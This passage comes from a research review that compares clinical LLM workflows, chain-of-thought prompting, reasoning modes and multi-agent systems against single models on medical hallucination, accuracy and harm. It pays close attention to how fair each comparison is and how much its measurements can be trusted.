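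In a smaller experiment, DeepLens's developers randomly picked ten cases that GPT-5.2 had got wrong and ten that it had got right. DeepLens solved eight of the first ten and all of the second. These samples cannot both be typical, because if DeepLens solved 80% of GPT-5.2's failures and all of its successes, it would score at least 80% on the whole benchmark, whatever GPT-5.2's own score, and DeepLens scored 60%. DeepLens also ran on its small model in this experiment, so the results do not show whether the workflow would improve GPT-5.2.

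DeepLens has the strictest check on invented patient facts of the workflows described here, because its software deletes any point whose quotation is missing from the fact table. The published evaluation covers only the final diagnosis, its cost and its speed, so it doesn't show whether this filter reduces invented facts. Counting the invented facts in DeepLens's answers with the filter on and off would test that.

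### Workflows tested by counting hallucinations

In *Dialectic-Med*, Lu and Su (2026) did count invented findings. In their workflow, one agent proposes a diagnosis from an image, a second searches the image for evidence against it, and a third decides between them. In their example, the first agent diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray and described "patchy consolidations" that were not there. The second pointed to a raised left diaphragm, a sign that the lung had lost volume. The final answer was a partly collapsed lung, with no mention of the consolidations.

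They compared the workflow with GPT-4o under chain-of-thought prompting, on questions about chest X-rays. The workflow also ran on GPT-4o.

| Measure | GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting | Dialectic-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with at least one hallucinated finding | 18.4% | 10.7% |
| Hallucinated findings, as a share of all findings mentioned | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Faithfulness to the image, rated by three radiologists (1–5) | 3.42 | 4.33 |
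| Accuracy | 65.0% | 72.5% |

Another experiment makes it more likely that the debate caused the drop. The second agent can challenge a diagnosis only if its evidence exceeds a set threshold. When Lu and Su doubled the usual threshold, so that few challenges went ahead, 11.5% of the findings were hallucinated, almost as many as with GPT-4o alone. When they lowered it to a third of the usual value, the hallucination rate stayed low, at 6.8%, but accuracy fell to 68.4% because the system rejected too many correct diagnoses.

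When the second agent had no image search and could argue only in words, accuracy was 63.2%, lower than for GPT-4o alone. Lu and Su report that such an agent tends to invent objections.

Lu and Su did not count omissions, so part of the drop in hallucinations could come from answers that mention fewer findings. They also report two accuracies for the same model with chain-of-thought prompting, 65.0% in the main comparison and 60.5% in the ablation, so the workflow's gain in accuracy could be 7 or 12 points. The workflow still raised accuracy by about 8 points on the same X-ray questions with the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Lu and Su counted hallucinations only for GPT-4o.

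*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, checks each claim against the guideline text and corrects the claims it rejects. An audit confirmed 284 hallucinations in the first drafts. After correction, 32 answers (1.7% of all answers) still contained a genuine error. One answer can contain several hallucinations, so these counts do not give an exact percentage reduction, but the decline is large. Experts judged 95% of the claims the system accepted to be clinically correct.

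The check also sent back roughly one acceptable claim for each hallucination it caught, since 44.7–50.6% of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations. Most rejections concerned wording that changed a threshold or the group of patients a recommendation covers, which is difficult to judge without reading the guideline closely. If the system corrects an acceptable claim by making it vaguer, it may remove something the doctor needed. The questions were about guidelines, so the result is evidence that the check helps against false medical claims, but it provides little evidence about invented patient facts.

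Counts like these depend heavily on the grader's rules. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reports a test in which an automated judge graded clinical notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. Under literal rules, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the rules allowed synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, it fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human graders found. Under the literal rules, the judge had penalized a note for using the drug name "lisinopril" where the conversation used the brand name Zestril.

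Changing the rules moved the rate by 26 points on the same notes, while Dialectic-Med's workflow reduced hallucinated sentences by about 8 points. Using the same judge before and after adding a workflow removes only part of this problem, because the workflow can also change how answers are worded. DeepLens, for example, has to quote its fact table word for word, so a literal judge could give it a lower hallucination rate than a model that states the same facts in its own words.

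## Whether step-by-step prompting reduces errors in one model

A workflow usually adds tools, retrieved documents and checks along with its steps, so its results rarely show what the steps alone contribute. Chain-of-thought prompting is a cleaner test because researchers give the same model the same case twice and change only the instruction, asking once for the answer alone and once for written reasoning before the answer. The test is still imperfect because written reasoning makes the response much longer, and scoring software may have trouble finding the answer in it.

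Two large studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of their comparisons. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that it lowered the scores of 82 of 95 models (86.3%). The percentages are similar by coincidence, as the first is a share of statistical comparisons and the second is a share of models. Neither shows how large the effect was.

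### Better answers to trick questions

Kim and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each Med-HALT question. The ordinary prompt contained only the question, so models could also explain their answers without the added sentence. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which removed over three-quarters of its errors.

Three of the seven Med-HALT tasks test reasoning. One gives the model a suggested answer that may be wrong, one gives it options that are all wrong, and one gives it nonsensical questions. The other four test memory, for example by having the model provide the title of a paper with a given ID number. The reasoning tasks suit step-by-step prompting, because a model that examines the options one at a time can discover that they are all wrong before it picks one. Reasoning seems less likely to help a model recall a title from an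 ID number. Kim and colleagues argue that written reasoning lets a model check itself, but comparing the answers doesn't show whether it did.

The hallucination score in the first version of their paper measured accuracy. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.25, so a model that was right 80% of the time scored 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. A correct choice earned the full point even if the explanation contained an invented fact. If the revised version scored answers the same way, the 86.4% means models fell for fewer traps, but their explanations may not have contained fewer false statements.

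### Lower scores on patient records

Wu and colleagues used 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included making a diagnosis, picking out drugs or events from a note, assigning codes and writing a summary. They compared two prompts, an instruction to give the answer without any explanation and an instruction to give a detailed step-by-step analysis before the answer. They scored only the final answer.

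GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and tried them on four models. Scores fell with every pair, so the wording of the original prompts does not explain the result. But the count of 82 models that declined includes drops of any size, one of them only 0.1 points.

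Wu and colleagues conclude that the loss is greater for weaker models. The strongest fifth of the models lost 5.8% of their score on average, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. The strongest models lost more points, however, at about 2.4 compared with about 1.9 for the weakest, because the weakest models had low scores to begin with.

Step-by-step prompting lowered scores more in cases where the model wrote longer reasoning. For four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by reasoning length and compared each group with the answer-only results for the same cases. As the reasoning got longer, the relative loss grew from about 5% to about 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA, a medical model. Answer-only scores fell much less across the same groups, so case difficulty alone does not explain the larger losses. However, a confusing note could cause both long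 reasoning and a wrong conclusion, in which case asking the model to be brief would not improve its score.

The losses were also larger when the reasoning had less in common with the patient's record. A program extracted the medical concepts from both texts and calculated two measures:

overlap = |R ∩ T| / |R ∪ T|

coverage = |R ∩ T| / |R|

Here R is the set of concepts in the record and T is the set in the model's reasoning. Suppose the record of the fictional woman with pneumonia contains fever, cough, penicillin allergy and pulmonary embolism, and the model's reasoning mentions fever, cough, pneumonia and a raised white cell count. The texts share two of six different concepts, so the overlap is 33%. The reasoning covers two of the four concepts in the record, so the coverage is 50%. Neither measure is a hallucination rate. The correct diagnosis, pneumonia, lowers the overlap as much as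 the invented white cell count does.

Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. This suggests that a workflow should use ordinary code for calculations and comparisons of laboratory values where possible.

### What the error audit can show

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to check four models' written reasoning for errors. The audit covered two diagnosis tasks and one on predicting whether a patient would die. The score changes in the table come from all 87 tasks.

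| Model | Change in score, in points | Reasoning with a hallucination | Reasoning with an omission | Incomplete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.5 | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.8 | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.0 | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | −3.0 | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and confirmed 97.2% of the hallucinations o3 flagged in it. That percentage does not measure how many hallucinations o3 missed. The expert also noticed models treating old conditions as current. The audit counted unsupported causal and temporal inferences as hallucinations, so its rates include some reasoning failures.

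These rates don't show that step-by-step prompting increased hallucination, because the answer-only outputs had no explanations to compare. They also give some reason to doubt that hallucinated reasoning caused the lower scores, since GPT-4o hallucinated least of the four models but lost the most points. However, the two measures cover different sets of tasks.

*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* also examines written reasoning without an answer-only comparison. It reports hallucinations in 35.3% of GPT-4's reasoning on medical questions and 56.3% of GPT-3.5's. Adding Med-RISE, a framework the researchers built around the models, reduced GPT-4's rate to 22.5%, so chain-of-thought prompting had left many hallucinations that a further intervention could remove.

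### Why the two findings differ

Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on exam questions in one experiment, which is evidence against the idea that it helps with short questions but not with long, messy records. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the smallest version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy was 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right ones wrong.

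In one case of organophosphate poisoning, MedGemma correctly identified the condition and named atropine as the antidote. Further reasoning then led it to choose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

In the same experiment, the effect of step-by-step prompting depended on whether the prompt included example questions. When Sadanandan and Behzadan included three, accuracy was 35.7% for direct answers and 40.8% for step-by-step answers. Without examples, step-by-step prompting lowered the same model's accuracy on the same questions.

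Some of the measured harm may come from the format of the answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited each output to 256 tokens and marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it. A long chain of reasoning could reach the limit before the model gave its answer. When they ignored the written answer and used the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, accuracy rose to 51.8%. Wu and colleagues also had trouble with format, and restricted their analysis of medical concepts to models that gave valid answers more than 90% of the time. Neither paper separates the points lost to bad reasoning from those lost to unreadable answers.

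A second possible explanation is that the studies used different tasks. Kim and colleagues measured hallucination with Med-HALT, where rechecking a question can reveal a trap. Wu and colleagues measured performance on record tasks, many of which require the model to find every drug or event in a note, with its details, and return them in a fixed format. The measures differ less than the tasks, because the Med-HALT score also depends on whether the answer is right. For summaries and free-text answers, however, Wu and colleagues measured how many words matched a reference, so a correct answer could lose points for using different words.

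Evidence from other fields also suggests that the benefit of step-by-step prompting depends on the task. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks, it helped much less or made results worse. It may therefore do little for tasks such as copying a dose from a discharge summary, which require little of either.

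The third possible explanation, the type of model, can't explain the whole conflict. The instruction may be redundant for models already trained to reason before answering, but both studies included such models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, made a moderate gain in the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper and lost 2.1 points in Wu and colleagues' tests.

A combination of task and answer format most likely explains the difference in results. Step-by-step prompting seems to help when a question contains a trap that a model can find by reasoning, and to hurt when the model has to return exact details from a record. Running the Med-HALT questions and the record tasks on the same models, with the same pair of prompts, would test this directly.

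### Prompts with more structure

More elaborate prompts also improve performance on some clinical tasks and worsen it on others. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 textbook cases. Each case had up to five multiple-choice tasks: listing possible diagnoses, taking immediate steps, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and recommending treatment.

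Chai and Zomorrodi compared a basic prompt with MedPrompt, which combines chain-of-thought reasoning, worked examples and a vote over shuffled answer options. With the version of MedPrompt that chose similar cases as examples, GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%. Llama gained 17.9 points on this task and Gemini gained 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and treatment scores fell for most or all of the models. They did not try MedPrompt on the final diagnosis because the models were already nearly perfect at it.

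If these results hold up, a workflow should use a structured prompt for choosing tests and a simpler one for listing diagnoses. But the evidence is weak. About 30% of the cases were used as worked examples, which left about 25 for testing, and few of the differences were statistically significant. The main score was the share of correct options that the model selected, so part of the gain in choosing tests could come from ordering more tests. MedPrompt also changes several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning. Because the models only chose from a list, Chai and Zomorrodi could not measure hallucination.

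The models also received the correct answers to all earlier tasks before each new one. In a real workflow, a disease missing from the first list might never be tested for.

### Having the model criticize its own answer

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, used examples of past errors to help a model correct itself. They first had BioMistral, a small medical model, answer 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries, and collected its 348 wrong answers. In one, the model correctly stated that a patient's hemoglobin had gone from 9.0 to 11.6 but concluded that it had not improved, which is a reasoning failure. In another, it hallucinated a fall as the cause of a broken leg that the record attributed to a drug.

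The correction procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews its answer and names the most serious error. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. The software finds the most similar discharge summary in the collection and adds the associated example to the prompt. The model then rewrites its answer.
4. The model checks the new answer and keeps the old one if the rewrite has made things worse.

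The last step could prevent losses like MedGemma's, where further reasoning replaced right answers with wrong ones. But it works only if the model can identify the better answer, and models often rate their own wrong answers as correct.

Accuracy rose for all five models, by 1.2 to 9.0 points, and the gain was statistically significant for three. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved most, from 76.9% to 85.9%. BioMistral gained only 2.3 points, which was not significant. Liao and colleagues report that the model could not follow the instruction to find its own mistakes, and that long discharge summaries left little room in its prompt for anything else.

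They also tried two chain-of-thought prompts on the same questions. With the first, the model extracted evidence from the record before answering. With the second, it answered first and gave its reasons afterwards. The first prompt resembles DeepLens's fact table, but no software checked the extracted evidence. The results were inconsistent across models. Examples without self-criticism did not work well either, so most of the benefit probably came from reviewing and correcting a specific answer.

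The size of the gains is less certain. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Liao and colleagues adjusted its results for known grading errors with the formula (observed accuracy − 0.154) / 0.80. This turns an observed gain of 7.2 points into the reported 9.0. GPT-4o's rate of accepting wrong answers, 0.154, is based on only 13 answers that human reviewers had judged wrong. GPT-4o accepted two of them.

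Liao and colleagues call the wrong answers hallucinations, but their categories also include omissions and vague answers. In their experiment, self-criticism produced more answers that matched the reference, but they did not count how many invented facts remained.

### Models that already reason before answering

Developers often let users switch a model's built-in reasoning, or "thinking", on or off. The tests by Wu and colleagues included eight sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, each with thinking on and off. The table gives the average scores across the eight sizes, calculated from the published results.

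| Qwen3 setting | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| Thinking on | 36.1 | 34.0 |

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode raised the score by about 4 points with the answer-only prompt, and every model size improved. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score whether thinking was on or off. Reasoning itself therefore does not seem to be harmful on patient records. One explanation is that post-training had taught Qwen3 to use its built-in reasoning well, while the step-by-step prompt made it write a second analysis that could introduce errors or spoil the format. The term "answer-only" is misleading when thinking is on, because the model still reasons before it answers.

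These models date from 2025. More recent results vary, and they mostly compare models with thinking on and off. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that thinking made little difference to Qwen models on medical questions, raising accuracy slightly but making the models somewhat less likely to decline to answer when they had that option. A model that declines less often has more chances to guess, so a small gain in accuracy could come with more hallucinations.

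The benefit can depend on how developers train the model. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), thinking improved the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B model by only 0.85 points on HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of health conversations. After further medical training produced separate thinking and non-thinking versions, the thinking version scored 9.61 points higher than the other. The same training hardly changed the thinking version's results on four multiple-choice tests, so testing only exam questions would have missed most of the benefit.

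More reasoning can also reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds where the correct facts are known. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on what it could observe directly, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% when it had to work out what would happen next (causal hallucination). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate events. The experiment was not medical, but causal errors were also common in Kim and colleagues' medical cases.

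Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy while still turning some right answers wrong. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters corrected 12.3% of its answers to factual questions when it switched to thinking, and changed 5.4% from right to wrong. MedGemma corrected a similar share, 12.2%, but changed 17.9% from right to wrong. MedGemma had more right answers to begin with, but it also lost a larger share of them, 38% compared with 22% for the smaller model. Whether thinking helps can therefore depend more on how many right answers a model loses than on how many wrong ones it corrects.

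Oh and colleagues (2026), writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found that models readily dropped correct reasoning after a misleading hint from a physician. They also found that several short attempts worked best on easier medical tasks, while complex tasks required an extended chain of thought.

There is less evidence on whether an explicit instruction still helps a model that already reasons. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared "answer directly" with "think step by step" on 198 PhD-level science questions, using both ordinary and reasoning models. They concluded that the instruction's value varies considerably between models and uses. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models plan scientific experiments, a four-step instruction improved the written prediction scores of all nine models tested. The quality of the experiments they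 proposed changed less, and sometimes got worse. Instructions evidently still affect what models write, but they can improve a model's explanations without improving its decisions.

A general request to think step by step is unlikely to help current reasoning models much in medicine and may do some harm. Instructions for a specific task, such as checking an answer against the record, have better support, though mostly from small models. A developer comparing a workflow with a single model should use the same thinking setting for both, because that setting affected Qwen3's performance on patient records more than the prompt did.

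None of these medical experiments counted false statements in explanations that differed only in whether the model used step-by-step reasoning. Such a comparison would be difficult because an answer without reasoning contains few statements to check. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking every system for a rationale and judging each claim in it separately, as well as scoring the answer. It turns off the models' reasoning modes, but researchers could use the same method to compare results with those modes on and off.

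## How workflows compare with single models in independent tests

Independent studies comparing workflows with single models have mostly found smaller gains than the workflows' developers did. Most tested multi-agent systems, in which several model instances, often given specialist roles, exchange responses and combine their answers. In some studies, one well-prompted model did as well as a multi-agent system, while in others the multi-agent system gave more accurate or less harmful advice. The results differ partly because the studies gave the single model different amounts of help.

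### What a fair comparison holds constant

A team of agents usually differs from a single model in several ways at once. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, list more generated answers, longer inputs, different prompts, an extra model that combines the results, and sometimes retrieval. If the team wins, any of these could be the reason. A fair comparison gives both sides the same four things:

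- The underlying model. If the workflow runs on a newer model than its competitor, the test partly measures progress between models.
- The information. A workflow that searches the medical literature should face a single model that has received the same passages.
- The tools. Software that runs code or measures an optic nerve can help a single model too.
- The amount of computation. A single model can also use a bigger budget, for instance by answering several times and taking a majority vote. Voting added little in the *ClinicalAgents* experiment, but a study has to include it to find out.

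A team of different models has no single underlying model to hold constant in the comparison, so the best baseline is the team's strongest member, because a hospital that can run the whole team can also run that model alone.

Answer length also matters when people or models grade the answers. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the multi-agent answers were 34% longer than the single agent's and cost twice as much. On the 22 questions where the two answers were similar in length, evaluators preferred the multi-agent answer 59% of the time in one set of ratings and 50% in the other. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but 22 questions are too few to rule out a real preference.

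### MedAgentBoard

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents, single models and conventional methods (smaller programs trained for one task) on four kinds of work: answering medical questions, rewriting research for lay readers, predicting outcomes from hospital records and analyzing clinical data. For text questions, the single model was DeepSeek-V3, as was every agent in three of the four teams. The fourth, ReConcile, mixed models. The table gives the accuracy of the best method in each group on multiple-choice questions.

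| Dataset | Single model, direct answer | Single model, best prompt | Best team | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 77.5% | 89.9% | 85.3% | 36.6% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 80.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% | 70.4% |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 66.9% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 91.4% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 67.5% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 89.1% |

On MedQA, the result depends on the baseline. The best team scored 7.8 points more than DeepSeek-V3 answering directly, but 4.7 points less than DeepSeek-V3 with chain-of-thought prompting and a vote over several answers. A developer who reported only the first comparison could have claimed a clear success. Each dataset contributed 200 questions, so 4.7 points is about nine questions, and the teams' leads amount to one question on PubMedQA and three on PathVQA. Their lead on VQA-RAD is larger, but a conventional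 program beat the best team on that dataset by 12 points.

When the models answered PubMedQA questions in their own words, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2 with a direct answer and the best team of agents scored 81.7. Chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered the single model's score to 83.6, so discussion between agents may not be the cause of the team's lower score. An automated judge graded these answers for correctness, relevance and factual consistency together, so the scores don't show how many facts each system invented.

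Zhu and colleagues tested how well systems predict deaths in hospital by measuring how often each gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived (guessing gives 50%). The best team scored 82.9% and its underlying model alone scored 76.9%, but the team used more computation because the single model answered only once. GPT-4o alone reached 86.0%, and a conventional network trained on hospital records reached 94.3%.

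Teams looked best in data analysis. On 12 tasks that involved building a predictive model, the OpenManus system got five right and the single model got one. But the comparison was unequal, because OpenManus could run its code and react to errors, while the single model only wrote code for others to run. On 12 simpler tasks that involved extracting data from one of the two hospital datasets, the single model and the best team each got 10 right.

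*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) also compared OpenManus with Llama-4, the model it ran on, in simulated consultations where the system had to question a patient before making a diagnosis. Llama-4 was right in 51.4% of cases and OpenManus in 48.1%. Prompting OpenManus to act as a physician's assistant raised its accuracy to 56.5%, and also encouraging it to use its tools raised this to 60.3%. Even the last figure was not significantly better than Llama-4's, although OpenManus used nearly 12 times as many tokens and took twice as long. On 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenManus was significantly more accurate than Llama-4 (30.3% to 23.2%), but it used about 106 times as many tokens, and the study did not let Llama-4 use a comparable number in either test.

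Liu and colleagues also found that the agents' built-in safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, yet hallucinations remained common. A high filtering rate doesn't mean that a workflow hallucinates less than a single model in its final answers. If a single model produces one hallucination per case, and a workflow produces 20 and filters out 90% of them, the workflow's answer still contains two.

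### Does a workflow need several agents?

Two studies from 2026 help separate the effect of a workflow's structure from the effect of having many agents. Their tests cover areas such as programming, mathematics and reading comprehension but no clinical tasks, so the results may not carry over to diagnosis.

Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one model run an entire workflow in a single conversation, following each agent's instructions in turn. They proved that this gives the same outputs, with the same probabilities, as separate agents that all run on that model and see the whole conversation. Both arrangements give the model the same text at the first step, and whenever their outputs match at one step, the input to the next step matches too. The proof also assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input and that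 the choice of next step depends only on the conversation.

The experiments mostly agreed with the proof. With GPT-4o mini, the single-model version of a workflow called OneFlow scored within 0.7 points of the multi-agent version on all six main benchmarks. A second workflow, AFlow, lost 3.7 points on one benchmark and at most two on the others when a single model ran it. Estimated costs fell, in one case from $1.44 to $0.53, but the estimates assume that the provider reuses the computation for earlier text. Xu and colleagues could measure speed directly on an open model, and running time hardly changed.

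The workflows still helped in these experiments. On a reading comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 with direct answers, 78.9 with chain-of-thought prompting and 81–83 with the workflows. Most of the gain came from chain-of-thought prompting, and the workflows added about two to four points.

The proof does not cover a workflow that hides earlier reasoning from a checker. Zhang and colleagues used such a checker to reject bad outlines of the optic nerve, which raised balanced accuracy considerably. Separate model instances may therefore be useful for checking even if they add nothing elsewhere.

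*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent. All seven ran on GPT-4.1, had the same tools available, and answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks in each of three runs.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
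| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it works, beat the single agent. It answered roughly 101 more questions correctly per run than the single agent, 65 of them from one reasoning benchmark. On GAIA, a separate test of research and tool use, it scored slightly below the single agent and used more than three times as many tokens.

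ChatEval's records suggest that discussion among agents can make answers worse. In one run on school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer for 371 problems. The team changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and six wrong answers to right ones. A diagnostic team that behaved like this would be right more often if it kept its first answer. However, the study compares complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of adding agents.

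### Potential harm in real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on doctors' requests for specialist advice. Unlike exam questions, which have one right answer, these requests usually call for a list of things to do. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and have since revised it. The 100 cases come from electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

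A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that the error was severe.

In the current version, individual systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The automated grader probably inflates this share somewhat, because it often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it.

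None of these figures is a hallucination rate, because the score depends on the actions a model recommends. An invented detail that left those actions unchanged would not affect it. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognized the reaction as severe, but advised going ahead with the next infusion at a slower rate. That advice is dangerous, although it contained no invented details about the patient.

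Wu and colleagues tested three workflows using frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a serial chain, a different model revises the first model's answer. In a parallel ensemble, one model combines several independent answers. Combinations of models did not always outperform a single model, and the gains depended on a strong model writing the final version.

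Teams that reviewed a different model's work scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher than a model reviewing its own work, with the same final model and number of agents. This comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness because both sides had the same cases and a similar number of model calls, and self-review is a single model with extra computation. The choice of final model mattered more than whether the team mixed models.

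The four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of severe harm. A workflow that includes retrieval could therefore do well here because of its sources, even if its division of labor contributed nothing.

### Councils of models in ophthalmology

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, report larger gains. They grouped 12 models into three councils of four, one each for leading commercial models, faster commercial models and open-source models. Each member diagnosed 100 written eye cases and proposed treatment. The members then reviewed and ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written each one, and a chair used the answers and reviews to write the final answer.

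| Council | Accuracy, members' average | Accuracy, council | Harmful answers, members' average | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The table compares each council with the average of its members, which the best member alone would also beat. GPT-5.2 alone did better than the fast council it belonged to. It gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often than the council, which puts its rate at about 9%, and it was more likely to give a complete treatment plan.

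The council also used more computation, making nine model calls per case (four answers, four reviews and a final synthesis), while each member working alone made one. A fairer test would let GPT-5.2 answer four times, review its own answers and combine them. Answer length is unlikely to explain the gains, because every answer had to contain one diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps.

Councils gave far fewer harmful answers than individual models. Harm that involved a wrong recommendation fell from 17.2% to 6.3% of all answers, and harm from omission alone fell from 13.8% to 9.7%. Because harm from omission fell less, it made up a larger share of the harm from councils (60.4%) than from individual models (44.5%). Misaghi and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus may discard relevant findings.

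An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.6, classified answers as harmful or not. A second judge agreed with it closely on diagnoses (kappa 0.856) but only moderately on harm (kappa 0.599). The open-source council reduced harm by 16.5 points according to the first judge's ratings and by 9 points according to the second's. Both judges' ratings showed less harm from all three councils, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

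### Mixing models or dividing the task

The favorable results from NOHARM and the eye councils came from teams of different models, while most teams in the less favorable studies ran on one model. This suggests that mixing models matters more than dividing the task, but the studies also differ in how fair their comparisons were.

| Comparison | Underlying model | Information and tools | Computation |
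|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, text questions | Same for three of four teams | Same | Best baseline also used several attempts |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Agents had extra tools | 12 to 106 times the tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | Same | Same | Similar |
| Fu and colleagues | Same | Same | Unequal, but reported |
| Wu and colleagues, mixed review against self-review | Same final model | Same | Same number of agents |
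| Misaghi and colleagues | Team against its members' average | Same | Nine calls against one |

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of mixing models more directly. Three "doctor" agents discussed each case under a supervisor, which wrote the final list of diagnoses. The doctors were either three copies of one model or one each of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three received the same instructions, so none had a specialist role.

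On a collection of rare-disease cases, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first 39.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone and 36.6% for three copies of Gemini. Yuan and colleagues suggest that copies of one model reinforce each other's mistakes. The mixed team had a larger advantage in placing the right diagnosis in the top ten, which it did 61.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% for Gemini alone.

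On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team scored 36.4% and three copies of o4-mini scored 35.8%, a difference of one case. The three copies, working with a supervisor, got six more cases right than a single o4-mini. Extra discussion therefore helped more than mixing models did on this benchmark.

Three copies of Gemini also scored much higher than Gemini alone on these reports (33.9% against 20.0%). But o4-mini, which supervised them, scored 32.1% alone, so the supervisor may account for much of the gain. In a smaller test on 40 rare-disease cases, replacing the o4-mini supervisor with Gemini raised the score of three o4-mini doctors from 15% to 32.5%. The mixed team scored at least 40% with every supervisor. NOHARM's results also depended heavily on which model finished the work.

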